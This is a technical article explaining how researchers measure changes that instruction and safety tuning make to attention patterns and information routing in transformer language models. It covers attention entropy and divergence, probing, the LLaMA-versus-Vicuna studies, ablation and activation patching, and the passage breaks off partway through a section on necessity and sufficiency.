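# Measuring how alignment training changes attention and information routing in language models

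## How attention moves information and what alignment training can change

Alignment training trains a language model to follow instructions, decline certain requests and answer in a recognisable manner. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Alignment training usually adjusts the network's existing weights, which are its numerical parameters, without adding new parts. After alignment training, the model answers a question that it might previously have followed with more questions of the same sort.

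The internal effects of alignment training are much less clear. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have tried to find out whether alignment training changes how information travels through a model, and whether they can trace the changes to particular parts. The influential superficial alignment hypothesis, which Laubrock (2026) tests in *Represented but misread*, implies that little changes. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it a format and a style. If that is right, alignment training should leave the model's internal representation of a text much as it was and change how the model gets from that representation to an answer.

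### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens, which can be words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and revises that vector at every layer. A typical model has several dozen layers. This produces a grid of internal states, one for each token position at each layer. A state can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final state at the last position by another matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

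When a prompt presents a text and then asks a question about it, information from the text can affect the answer only if it reaches the last position. Laubrock points out that it can get there directly or through the question's tokens.

The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. What one layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

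$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering the layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the layer's attention output is added. The MLP, or feed-forward block, expands the vector at each position to a much larger one, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. It processes each position separately, with the same weights, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

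Because the equation is a sum, it makes sense to ask what a single part contributed. That contribution is only some of the part's effect, since later layers also respond to what it wrote.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

An attention layer consists of attention heads working in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) examined 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba.

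The equation for attention goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. For one head at token $i$ it comes to

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

An attention head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices. One yields a query $q_i$ for the current token, and the others yield a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each token the head can read, including the current one. The dot product of query and key is a matching score, and dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of these vectors, keeps the scores from growing with vector size. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head uses these weights to average the values, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts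 the average into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

In that equation, queries and keys determine where the head reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes as a result. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable, and a small invented example shows why this matters for measuring training. The text is the three tokens "Do not enter", and the head is at "enter". To keep the arithmetic short, we follow the head's output along a single direction of the residual stream.

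| Token | Score | Exponential of score | Attention weight | What the head would write from it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −2 | −0.18 |
| not | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.66 |
| enter | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

Each weight is the token's exponential divided by the total, 11.11, and the head's total output is 2.48. Suppose training raises the score of "Do" from 0 to 2. The weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and the output drops to 0.84. "Enter" lost about a third of its weight even though its score did not change, because the weights must sum to one.

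Suppose instead that training leaves all the scores unchanged but shrinks what the head copies from "not" along this direction from 4 to 1.54. Later layers again receive 0.84, but a plot of the attention pattern would show only the first change.

A head's queries and keys depend on both its weights and the residual stream, which earlier layers have written to. If tuning alters an early layer, a head much further up can begin to attend to different tokens even though its own weights have not changed. A different attention pattern is therefore evidence of a change in the head's weights, in earlier parts of the model, or in both.

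This description fits some newer models less well. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, so a change to the shared matrices affects all of those heads. Loos and Eberle (2026) note in *KV-Cache Patching* that 24 of the 32 attention layers in Qwen3.5-4B use linear attention, which compresses the preceding context into a fixed-size state. Those layers have no softmax weights to inspect, so a method that depends on attention patterns applies to only a quarter of the model's layers.

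### From base model to tuned model

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training. The base model is the checkpoint after pretraining and before any instruction, preference or safety training, and the tuned model is the result of that later training. Most comparisons are between these two models. If the developer has also released the checkpoints in between, researchers can follow a change from stage to stage.

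Supervised instruction tuning is normally the first of these stages. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to predict the responses, using the same kind of next-token objective as in pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the aim as teaching the model to follow instructions and format its answers well.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, without needing a separate model to score the responses.

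In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a second model trained to predict human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a fixed rule instead, such as checking whether the final number in a mathematics answer is correct.

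Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, went through all of these. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then applied supervised tuning, DPO and RLVR, and made checkpoints public throughout. They also trained a variant by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, in some versions on mathematics or code alone. Such reasoning-only training needs its own name because it has little to do with making a model behave acceptably.

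According to the same document, the Olmo team ran a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and tuning, and deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for tuning. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore already learned much of what tuning is supposed to introduce, so any comparison between it and its tuned version will understate the effect of instruction data.

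Tuned models also take their input in a particular form, set by a chat template. The template turns a conversation into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where each message begins and whether it comes from the system (standing directions on how to behave), the user or the assistant. All the stages of tuning rely on this formatting, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The tuned model still only continues a sequence, and the last markers indicate that an assistant's reply comes next.

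Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* describes two models that different developers tuned from Mistral-7B with different markers; either performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. This dependence on markers makes it awkward to compare a tuned model fairly with its base. If a researcher gives the base model bare text and the tuned model the same text inside its template, they process different tokens, and some of the difference in their attention comes from the input. If both get the template, the base model processes markers that may have meant nothing in its training.

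### What a probe can detect

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to test whether a weighted sum of their values predicts some property of the input. The idea comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and probes are now the usual evidence for claims that a model "detects" or "represents" something, such as a topic's sensitivity.

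That evidence can be very weak. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 matched controls, using states of 4,096 numbers each. The probes separated the two groups perfectly. They also separated food from technology perfectly, and in Qwen3-8B they perfectly fit randomly shuffled labels at every layer from the third onward. A plane can almost always separate 48 points in 4,096 dimensions, however they are labelled. True and shuffled labels gave different results only on prompts left out of training, where accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, or chance, for the shuffled labels but stayed at 73 to 100 per cent for the true labels across eight models.

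A probe that passes on unseen prompts shows that the information is present in the model's internal representations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) discusses this limit in *Probing Classifiers*, describing the method as correlational. For example, Laubrock found that in six open base models and their tuned versions, probes could distinguish human-written German texts from AI-written ones quite well, while the models' own answers could not and often ranked the texts in the wrong order.

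### Three meanings of routing

Writers on this subject use the word "routing" for at least three different things.

Information routing is the path by which information at one token or layer affects a later token, layer or output. According to Loos and Eberle, an earlier token influences a later one through the key and value vectors that the model computed for the earlier token. A path can have several steps. For example, one head may carry information from the text to the question, and another may carry it from there to the last position.

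Policy routing is Frank's term for the computation that turns detected content into a kind of response, such as an answer or a refusal. The earlier of Frank's two papers infers it from interventions. If an intervention changes how the model responds while a probe still finds the content, then the intervention has changed the routing and left the detection intact. This defines policy routing by its function, so it need not correspond to any particular component. Attention heads might carry it out, or feed-forward blocks, or a mixture spread across much of the network.

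Expert routing occurs in mixture-of-experts models, which have many feed-forward blocks, called experts, in a layer where an ordinary transformer has one. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token. In the notation of *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), it selects the top $k$ of $E$ experts, and its parameters are separate from theirs, so training can change either set. Expert routing determines which weights process each token but doesn't move information between tokens.

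### Difference, dependence and attribution

The claim that an attention head "is responsible for" something a tuned model does and its base model does not could mean three different things. The literature often conflates them, so they should have separate names.

The difference claim is that the component's weights, the tokens it attends to, or its output differ after training. Anyone with both checkpoints can check this. The dependence claim is that the tuned behaviour depends on the component, so disabling the component weakens the behaviour. A researcher can test this using only the tuned model. The attribution claim is that the change training made to the component accounts for the new behaviour. This is the claim people usually care about, and it is the hardest to support because it requires undoing that change while keeping the component.

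Dependence and attribution can differ greatly, as a hypothetical example shows. A tuned model opens its reply to almost every medical question with advice to see a doctor, and its base model never does. In the tuned model, one attention head reads the medical words in the question and writes a "medical topic" signal at the last position. Disabling that head reduces the number of replies with the advice from 96 out of 100 to 8, so the advice does depend on the head.

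But the same head in the base model has the same weights and writes the same signal, which the base model uses to keep its continuations in medical vocabulary. Training instead changed a feed-forward block several layers later, which now converts the signal into the advice. Replacing the tuned model's head with the base model's version leaves the advice in 96 of 100 replies, as before, so the attribution claim fails for the head. Replacing the feed-forward block with the base model's version almost eliminates the advice.

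The attribution would fail even if training had changed the head slightly, enough for its attention pattern to look different on a plot. The head would then differ from the base model's version and the advice would depend on it, which a reader could easily mistake for proof of attribution. But swapping in the base model's version of the head would still leave the advice in place.

In real models, the change may not belong to any single component. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, compared several models that different developers had tuned from the same base, Llama-3.1-8B. On mathematics prompts, the late layers of OpenMath2, a model tuned for mathematics, worked about as well with the output of the base model's early layers as with the output of OpenMath2's own early layers. In several instruction-following models, the late layers lost much of their effect when given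 the base model's early-layer output. These late layers do contribute, but their contribution depends on changes that training made to earlier layers. Studying the late layers alone would not reveal this dependence.

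## Measuring how attention patterns differ before and after tuning

A researcher can test whether tuning changed which tokens a model attends to by giving the base and tuned models the same text and comparing every head's attention weights. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and each head produces 5,050 weights on a 100-token text. Because there are so many weights, researchers reduce them to a few summary numbers, which don't capture some real changes.

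### Entropy, divergence and attention share

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026), a paper on running models with long inputs, gives the usual formula for the attention pattern at token $i$:

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

The entropy of a head's attention weights ranges from zero, when all the weight is on one token, to $\log n$, when the weight is spread evenly over $n$ tokens. In the "Do not enter" example from the previous section, the original weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 have an entropy of 0.83, using natural logarithms. When training raised the score of "Do", the weights became 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16 and the entropy rose to 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens.

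Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens get the weight. If training had swapped the weights of "Do" and "not", the entropy would still be 0.83, but the head's output would have gone from 2.48 to about −1. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives the same warning: low entropy doesn't show what a head attends to or imply that the model does a task better. The maximum entropy also depends on the length of the prompt, so entropies from prompts of different lengths are hard to compare. Averages can mislead too. *From Rigid to Dynamic* plots entropy for individual heads and finds that in some it stays near zero throughout a text, while in others it rises and falls from one token to the next.

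Divergence compares two patterns token by token, so it does register an exchange of weights. The basic form is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a pattern $P$ and a pattern $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the patterns are identical, and otherwise its value can depend on the direction of comparison. For "Do not enter" it is 0.27 from the old pattern to the new one and 0.39 from new to old. Averaging the two directions gives a symmetric value of 0.33. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also symmetric, but it compares each pattern with the midpoint of the two and averages the results. It is only 0.08 for this example, and its maximum is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A divergence value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

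The simplest measure is attention share, the total weight that a head gives to some class of tokens, such as the words of an instruction. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) measures it in two ways, as the average weight that all the tokens in a text give to the first token, and as the average weight they give to a token a fixed distance back, from zero to three places. Attention share is easy to interpret, but the researcher has to choose the classes in advance, and the measure misses shifts between tokens within a class.

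Comparing individual heads also requires a rule for pairing them. A tuned model usually has the same layout as its base, and each of its heads started out as the head in the same place in the base model, so the pairing is obvious. When the layouts differ, the choice of rule can change the result considerably. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a model with half as many layers that developers trained to imitate it. The attention patterns of paired heads had an average cosine similarity of 0.894 when the researchers matched layers by relative depth, but 0.631 when they matched layers by number, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

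### The LLaMA comparisons of 2023

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's LLaMA with two instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Alpaca was tuned on 52,000 demonstrations generated by GPT-3, and Vicuna on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations shared by users. The researchers gave each model the sentences of five English science articles one at a time, each about ten words long. In each layer, they averaged the attention across all heads, then calculated the divergence between the base and tuned models' averages.

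The paper calls its measure Jensen–Shannon divergence, but its formula is half the sum of the two KL divergences, added up over every word in the sentence. The result has no upper limit and tends to grow with sentence length.

Gao and colleagues counted a divergence in attention as large if it exceeded the divergence between two releases of Vicuna 13B, which had the same training data and differed only in details such as the separators between messages. On plain sentences, Vicuna 13B diverged from LLaMA by more than this, but Vicuna 7B and both sizes of Alpaca did not. The result was the same when an instruction preceded the sentence. Increasing model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters, however, produced divergences well above this threshold in LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. The paper concludes that instruction tuning has only a limited effect on the general distribution of attention.

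That conclusion calls for caution because the threshold it relies on is the distance between two tuned models. If both had moved a long way from LLaMA in somewhat different directions, they could be as far from each other as either was from LLaMA, and a substantial change would fall below the threshold. The comparison with model size isn't quite fair either, because the 7B and 13B models came from separate pretraining runs, while each tuned model began as a copy of its base.

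Averaging over heads is a bigger problem because it can hide changes in individual heads. If one head moves 0.2 of its weight onto a token and another head in the same layer moves 0.2 away from it, the average stays the same. Another result in the same paper suggests that tuning did make changes that the average hides. Gao and colleagues used a weighted combination of the separate heads in each layer to predict people's eye movements as they read the same sentences. Alpaca 13B fit native speakers' eye movements significantly worse than LLaMA in 16 of the 40 layers and significantly better in 4. The best layer's score fell only slightly, from 55.7 to 55.1 per cent of the level at which human readers predict one another. At 13 billion parameters, then, tuning seems to have made many small changes throughout the network. In the 7B models, about as many layers fit better as fit worse.

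The researchers put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:" in front of each sentence and measured how much this changed attention among the sentence's own words. As a control, they used a prefix of five random words. The instructions changed attention in all the models, including untuned LLaMA, and most of all in the early layers. In the deeper layers, the effect shrank in LLaMA but grew in the tuned models, Alpaca and Vicuna. In most layers, the random words changed attention no more in the tuned models than in LLaMA.

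This is better evidence than the plain comparison because each model serves as its own baseline and the control rules out a general reaction to extra text. It suggests that pretraining already gave LLaMA some sensitivity to instructions, and that tuning extended it into the layers closest to the output. But the measure covers only the words of the original sentence, with their weights rescaled to sum to one, so it can't show whether the tuned models paid more attention to the instruction. Gao and colleagues also tried only two instructions and one random prefix, and they recorded attention only while the models predicted a single next token. They acknowledge that the patterns might differ as a model goes on to write a reply.

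Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, came closer to testing whether tuned models use the instruction. They compared LLaMA with Vicuna, and Mistral with its instruction-tuned version, on the kinds of requests users make. They first estimated how much the probability of each word in a reply would fall if a given prompt word were missing. Unlike a measure of attention, this estimate covers every route by which the prompt word could affect the reply. They then calculated an "importance density", which is high for prompt words that matter to many words of the reply.

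| Test set | Vicuna, instruction followed | Vicuna, not followed | All Vicuna replies | All LLaMA replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

*Average importance density of instruction words, from Wu and colleagues. Higher values mean that the instruction influences more of the reply.*

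Instruction words mattered more in replies that followed the instruction than in replies that didn't, and more in Vicuna's replies than in LLaMA's. The standard deviations are around 0.5, so the values for individual replies overlap a great deal. The two models are also hard to compare this way because each wrote its own replies. In the paper's main example, a prompt asks for the tone of an email. Both models begin by repeating the email, but only Vicuna then analyses it, and an analysis of tone depends on the request for one. Some of the gap between the models may therefore reflect what they wrote, and it's unclear how much would remain if both had processed the same reply.

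Wu and colleagues extracted pairs of words that each attention head tends to relate, keeping pairs likely to occur near each other in text. Each head's pairs changed considerably after tuning. Pairs involving instruction verbs became more common, especially in the early and middle layers, while pairs involving ordinary verbs showed no similar increase. They conclude that attention heads directly influence how the model understands instructions. The result doesn't establish this, because a head can come to associate more words with instruction verbs without the model's replies depending on the change. The finding also concerns word associations rather than the weights a head assigns on a particular prompt.

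The two papers find changes at different depths, but they don't contradict each other. Wu and colleagues looked at which words attention heads relate, while Gao and colleagues looked at how an instruction changes the way the model processes the sentence that follows it. An early head that responds more strongly to "translate" could produce both results, because later layers use its output.

### Evidence from newer models

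The LLaMA results are now old, and newer studies have used other models and measures. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, tested seven base models and eight tuned ones, from five families, on repeated words. The models had to classify nouns as living or nonliving, and each noun appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words between appearances. The researchers measured how much the gap in log-probability between the right and wrong answers had grown by the fourth appearance.

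Repetition increased the right answer's advantage over the wrong one by between 5.04 and 6.89 in every base model, regardless of how many words came in between. Most of the tuned models gained less, and in most of them the gain shrank as the number of intervening words grew. In two tuned models, repetition made the right answer less likely relative to the wrong one. The contrast between base and tuned models held in Llama 3 when Ren and Wang reworded the prompt in three ways, so the original phrasing probably doesn't explain it.

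In base models, the gain from repeating a word correlated with attention to its earlier occurrences. When Ren and Wang disabled heads that retrieve those occurrences, the gain fell sharply in base models only. So the tuned models seem to depend less on this simple form of retrieval. Ren and Wang call the base models "automatic" and the tuned ones "controlled", terms from cognitive psychology. The measurements don't really require that interpretation. Tuned models might, for instance, give more weight to something else in the context, which would dilute the effect of repetition.

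Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the internal states of different models. For each text, they took a layer's state at the last token and found the ten other texts with the most similar states. They then counted how many of those ten were also among the text's ten nearest neighbours in a layer of another model. With 2,048 texts, about 0.5% of neighbours would match by chance.

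One of Wolfram and Schein's comparisons was between Google's Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version. On ordinary web text, the two models agreed strongly at corresponding layers throughout the network. On prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, agreement was much lower in the later layers. Wolfram and Schein suggest that later layers may handle functions that instruction tuning targets, while earlier layers handle functions common to both models, such as parsing grammar. They also note that the developers may have trained only the later layers.

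The late states may also differ because they are close to the model's prediction of the next token, and the two models predict different things after an instruction. The tuned model predicts the start of an answer, while the base model may predict more of the instruction. Their late states would then differ even if tuning had changed little of the earlier computation.

In both Gemma and LLaMA, the tuned model closely resembled its base on ordinary text, but the deeper layers differed when instructions were involved. This agreement is encouraging because the two measures are quite different. However, the Gemma measure uses the residual stream, which combines contributions from feed-forward blocks and attention heads, so it can't show that the difference in the deeper layers came from attention.

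### Separating the pattern from the values

Even a well-measured change in an attention pattern leaves open how much the head's output changed, since tuning may have altered the values as well. Let $A$ be the head's weights in the base model and $V$ what it would write from each token, with $A'$ and $V'$ for the tuned model. The change in output is then

$$A'V' - AV = (A' - A)V + A'(V' - V)$$

The first term is the effect of changing the pattern while keeping the old values. The second is the effect of then changing the values while keeping the new pattern.

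An invented case shows a catch in this. Attention to one token rises from 0.05 to 0.25, entirely at the expense of a second token whose value is zero in both models. At the same time, the first token's value rises from 2 to 3. The head's output goes from 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a change of 0.65. The equation credits 0.40 of that to the pattern and 0.25 to the values. But it would be just as correct to change the values first:

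$$A'V' - AV = (A' - A)V' + A(V' - V)$$

| Order | Credited to the pattern | Credited to the values |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern changes first | 0.20 × 2 = 0.40 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| Values change first | 0.20 × 3 = 0.60 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |

The pattern accounts for either 62 or 92 per cent of the change, depending on the order, and the data give no reason to prefer either figure. The two orders differ by 0.20, which is the product of the change in weight (0.20) and the change in value (1), and this part of the output exists only because both changed. A researcher can report it separately or average the two orders, which gives 0.50 for the pattern and 0.15 for the values, but the average is only a convention. When tuning changes both the pattern and the values, there may be no single answer to how much of the change was due to attention.

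The second token in this example lost 0.20 of the head's attention, and that loss alone had no effect on the output because the token's value was zero. If the head had moved the same weight to a third token whose value was also zero, the output would not have changed, but a divergence measure would still have recorded the move.

Value vectors near zero matter in practice because of attention sinks. In many models, heads put a large share of their weight on the first token of the sequence, whatever it is. The usual explanation is that a head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and a token with a very small value vector adds little to the head's output. If the sink is included, it may dominate the comparison.

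Leaving out the special token that opens every sequence causes a different problem, because it can hide a change in how much attention the words receive. Gao and colleagues dropped this token because their human readers never saw it, and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. Suppose a base model's head gives 0.90 of its attention to the opening token and 0.06 and 0.04 to two words, and after tuning these weights become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The words now receive five times as much attention, but their rescaled weights are 0.6 and 0.4 in both models, so the divergence is zero.

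Rescaling can also exaggerate a small change. If the opening token keeps 0.98 of the attention and the two words swap weights of 0.015 and 0.005, the head has moved only one per cent of its attention, but the rescaled pattern goes from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.75. Reporting the sink's share alongside the divergence would reveal both cases.

Gao and colleagues measured how well three simple patterns predict attention: attention to the first word of the sentence, to the previous word, or to the current word. In the deeper layers, these patterns predicted attention better in tuned models than in LLaMA. In the second quarter of the network, they predicted it slightly less well. A head can follow any of these patterns without responding to the text's meaning, so part of what tuning changed in the deeper layers may have little to do with instructions.

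### Templates, prompts and replies

A chat template can change all of these measures without any training. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over a 20-token request has an entropy of $\log 20$, or 3.00, and gives the request all of its attention. If 15 template tokens are added around the request, the same head, still spreading its attention evenly, has an entropy of 3.56 and gives the request 57 per cent. Someone comparing a base model on the bare request with a tuned model on the formatted one might conclude that tuning had drawn attention away from the user's words.

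Giving both models the template makes their attention weights numerically comparable, but it may change how the base model behaves. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes that the tags in common formats suggest instruction following, and that formatting may affect how easily a language model begins to follow instructions. Such a tag might prompt this behavior in a base model trained on many question-and-answer pages. Leaving the template out for both models tests the tuned model outside the conditions its developers trained it for, so it makes sense to run the comparison with and without the template and see which differences appear in both cases.

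In safety-tuned models, important information may collect in the template. Leong and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that these models tend to shift attention from the user's instruction to the template tokens when a request is harmful. They argue that the models' safety behaviour relies too heavily on the template, and they recommend training that reduces this reliance.

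A fall in direct attention to the request doesn't mean that the models ignore it or that less of its information reaches the reply. A head that attends to a template token reads whatever earlier layers have written there. In many templates, some markers come after the user's message, so they can already hold information about the request. The request may therefore reach the reply through the template, and an attention pattern shows only one step of that path.

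The finding also compares two kinds of request in models that have already had safety training. To show that training caused the shift, a researcher would need to measure the same contrast in the base models. This raises the template problem again, because the base models may never have learned to store anything at those markers.

Whether tuning appears to change attention also depends partly on the prompts. If Wolfram and Schein had used only web text in the Gemma comparison, they would have found little effect of tuning. Results from IFEval alone would have suggested that tuning had changed the later layers generally. When a study reports a single average over one kind of prompt, the choice of prompt settles the answer before the researchers measure anything. Including some prompts on which tuning should matter and some on which it shouldn't helps readers judge the size of a change.

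Once two models begin their replies with different words, each later token has a different context, and differences in attention accumulate for that reason alone. Researchers can avoid this by having both models process the same fixed reply. However, if the tuned model wrote that reply, the base model might never have produced it, which could bias the comparison. Using replies from both models and checking whether the result is the same for each set would at least reveal this bias.

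### Whether attention can explain behaviour

Even if a study accounts for all of this and finds that the tuned model's heads attend more to instructions, the added attention may not be why the model follows them. Researchers argued over this kind of inference well before current models existed.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied attention layers added to recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They found that the attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, such as the effect of removing a word. They also searched for very different attention weights that would leave the output nearly the same, and often found them. They argued that if two incompatible patterns lead to the same prediction, one shouldn't present either as the reason for it.

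The "Do not enter" example shows how this can happen. The weights 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16 gave an output of 0.84 along the direction in question. Weights of 0, 0.21 and 0.79 also give 0.84, although the head now puts no attention on "Do" and most of it on "enter", from which it copies nothing.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights one input at a time while holding the rest of the network fixed. In training, the attention weights are learned together with everything else in the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights, then used each set of weights to guide a simpler model. The original weights helped the simpler model more than the alternatives did, which suggests that they had captured something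 real about the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. On some of the datasets, though, models with uniform attention did about as well as those with learned attention, so there was little for attention to explain.

The reply is partly convincing. Learned attention isn't arbitrary, and a consistent change in it after tuning is worth investigating. But neither side showed that one can identify the cause of a behaviour from attention weights alone, and doing so is harder in a transformer. The networks they studied had a single attention layer close to the output, whereas a transformer has dozens, so a new pattern may only reflect a change in an earlier layer, and later layers may cancel its effect. Testing whether a new pattern affects the model's behaviour requires an intervention such as activation patching, which replaces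 a head's output and measures how the answer changes.

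## Testing whether a component causes a behaviour

A head's attention pattern can change without affecting what the model writes, so testing whether a behaviour depends on the head requires studying its output. Researchers can calculate what the head contributed to the answer, remove its output, or insert that output into a run that lacked it. These tests measure different things and can give conflicting results for the same head.

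Researchers developed most of these methods on small artificial tasks with single-token answers. In the best-known task, indirect object identification, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". The usual score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes how GPT-2 does this task with three groups of attention heads. The first group detects that "John" occurs twice. The second group, the inhibition heads, turns this into a signal at the last position that steers attention away from "John". The third group, the mover heads, then attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output.

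### Direct logit attribution and ablation

The model rescales the final residual stream, which is the sum of everything the components wrote, before multiplying it by the matrix that gives the logits. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that if the rescaling is treated as fixed for a given prompt, the logit of a token $t$ splits into one term per component:

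$$\text{logit}(t) = \sum_i w_t \cdot c_i + b_t$$

Here $c_i$ is the output of component $i$ at the last position, $w_t$ is the matrix row for token $t$ with the rescaling included, and $b_t$ is a constant. The term $w_t \cdot c_i$ is the component's direct logit attribution, the part of the token's score that comes directly from that component. Calculating it takes a single run of the model and no intervention.

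Direct logit attribution leaves out the effects a component has through later components. In the "John and Mary" task, mover heads have large attributions, but the heads that detect the repeated "John" can have attributions near zero, even though the movers depend on their signal.

Ablation includes these indirect effects. The researcher replaces a component's output, runs the rest of the model with the replacement, and measures how far the score falls. This tests whether the behaviour depends on the component, directly or indirectly.

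Ablation replaces a component's output with something else. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on some other text. Zeros can push the residual stream into an unusual state. Rushing and Nanda found a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model, that added to the correct token's score, yet replacing its output with zeros sometimes raised that score. Resampling gives more realistic outputs but noisier results, because the results depend heavily on which text supplies the replacement. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used replacements from 15 different prompts for resample ablation.

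### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one relevant respect, and tests which components carry the difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
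3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carried information that matters to the answer. Researchers usually express the result as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

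Suppose the score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The score is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt, and 1 on the corrupted prompt after the researcher restores one head's clean output. The effect is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so restoring this head's output alone closes half the gap. The same formula works for cross-model activation patching, where the saved activation comes from another checkpoint.

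An effect can also be negative or greater than 1, and it becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted scores are close together. With a clean score of 0.2, a corrupted score of 0 and a patched score of 0.6, the effect is 3, although patching raised the score by only 0.6. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports this problem in a similar ratio that researchers use to score whole circuits. The worst scores tended to come from prompts on which the model's behaviour was weak, so they were often a poor measure of the circuit's quality.

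The choice of score also affects which heads patching detects. Zhang and Nanda advise against using the probability of the right answer because it can hide heads that lower that probability. In one of their experiments, the corrupted prompt already left the right name with a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head known to suppress the right name therefore fell below their detection threshold. The logit difference has no such floor, and it also cancels out the effect of heads that raise the logits of all names equally.

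### Necessity and sufficiency

Under a stated measure, a component's signal is necessary for an effect if removing the signal weakens the effect, and sufficient if inserting the signal produces it. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests sufficiency, and patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests necessity.

Inserting a head's signal and removing it can give opposite results. In a hypothetical example, two heads' signals are both present in the clean run, which scores 4, and both absent in the corrupted run, which scores −2. The table shows the effect of inserting or removing one head's signal, as a share of the 6-point gap between the runs.

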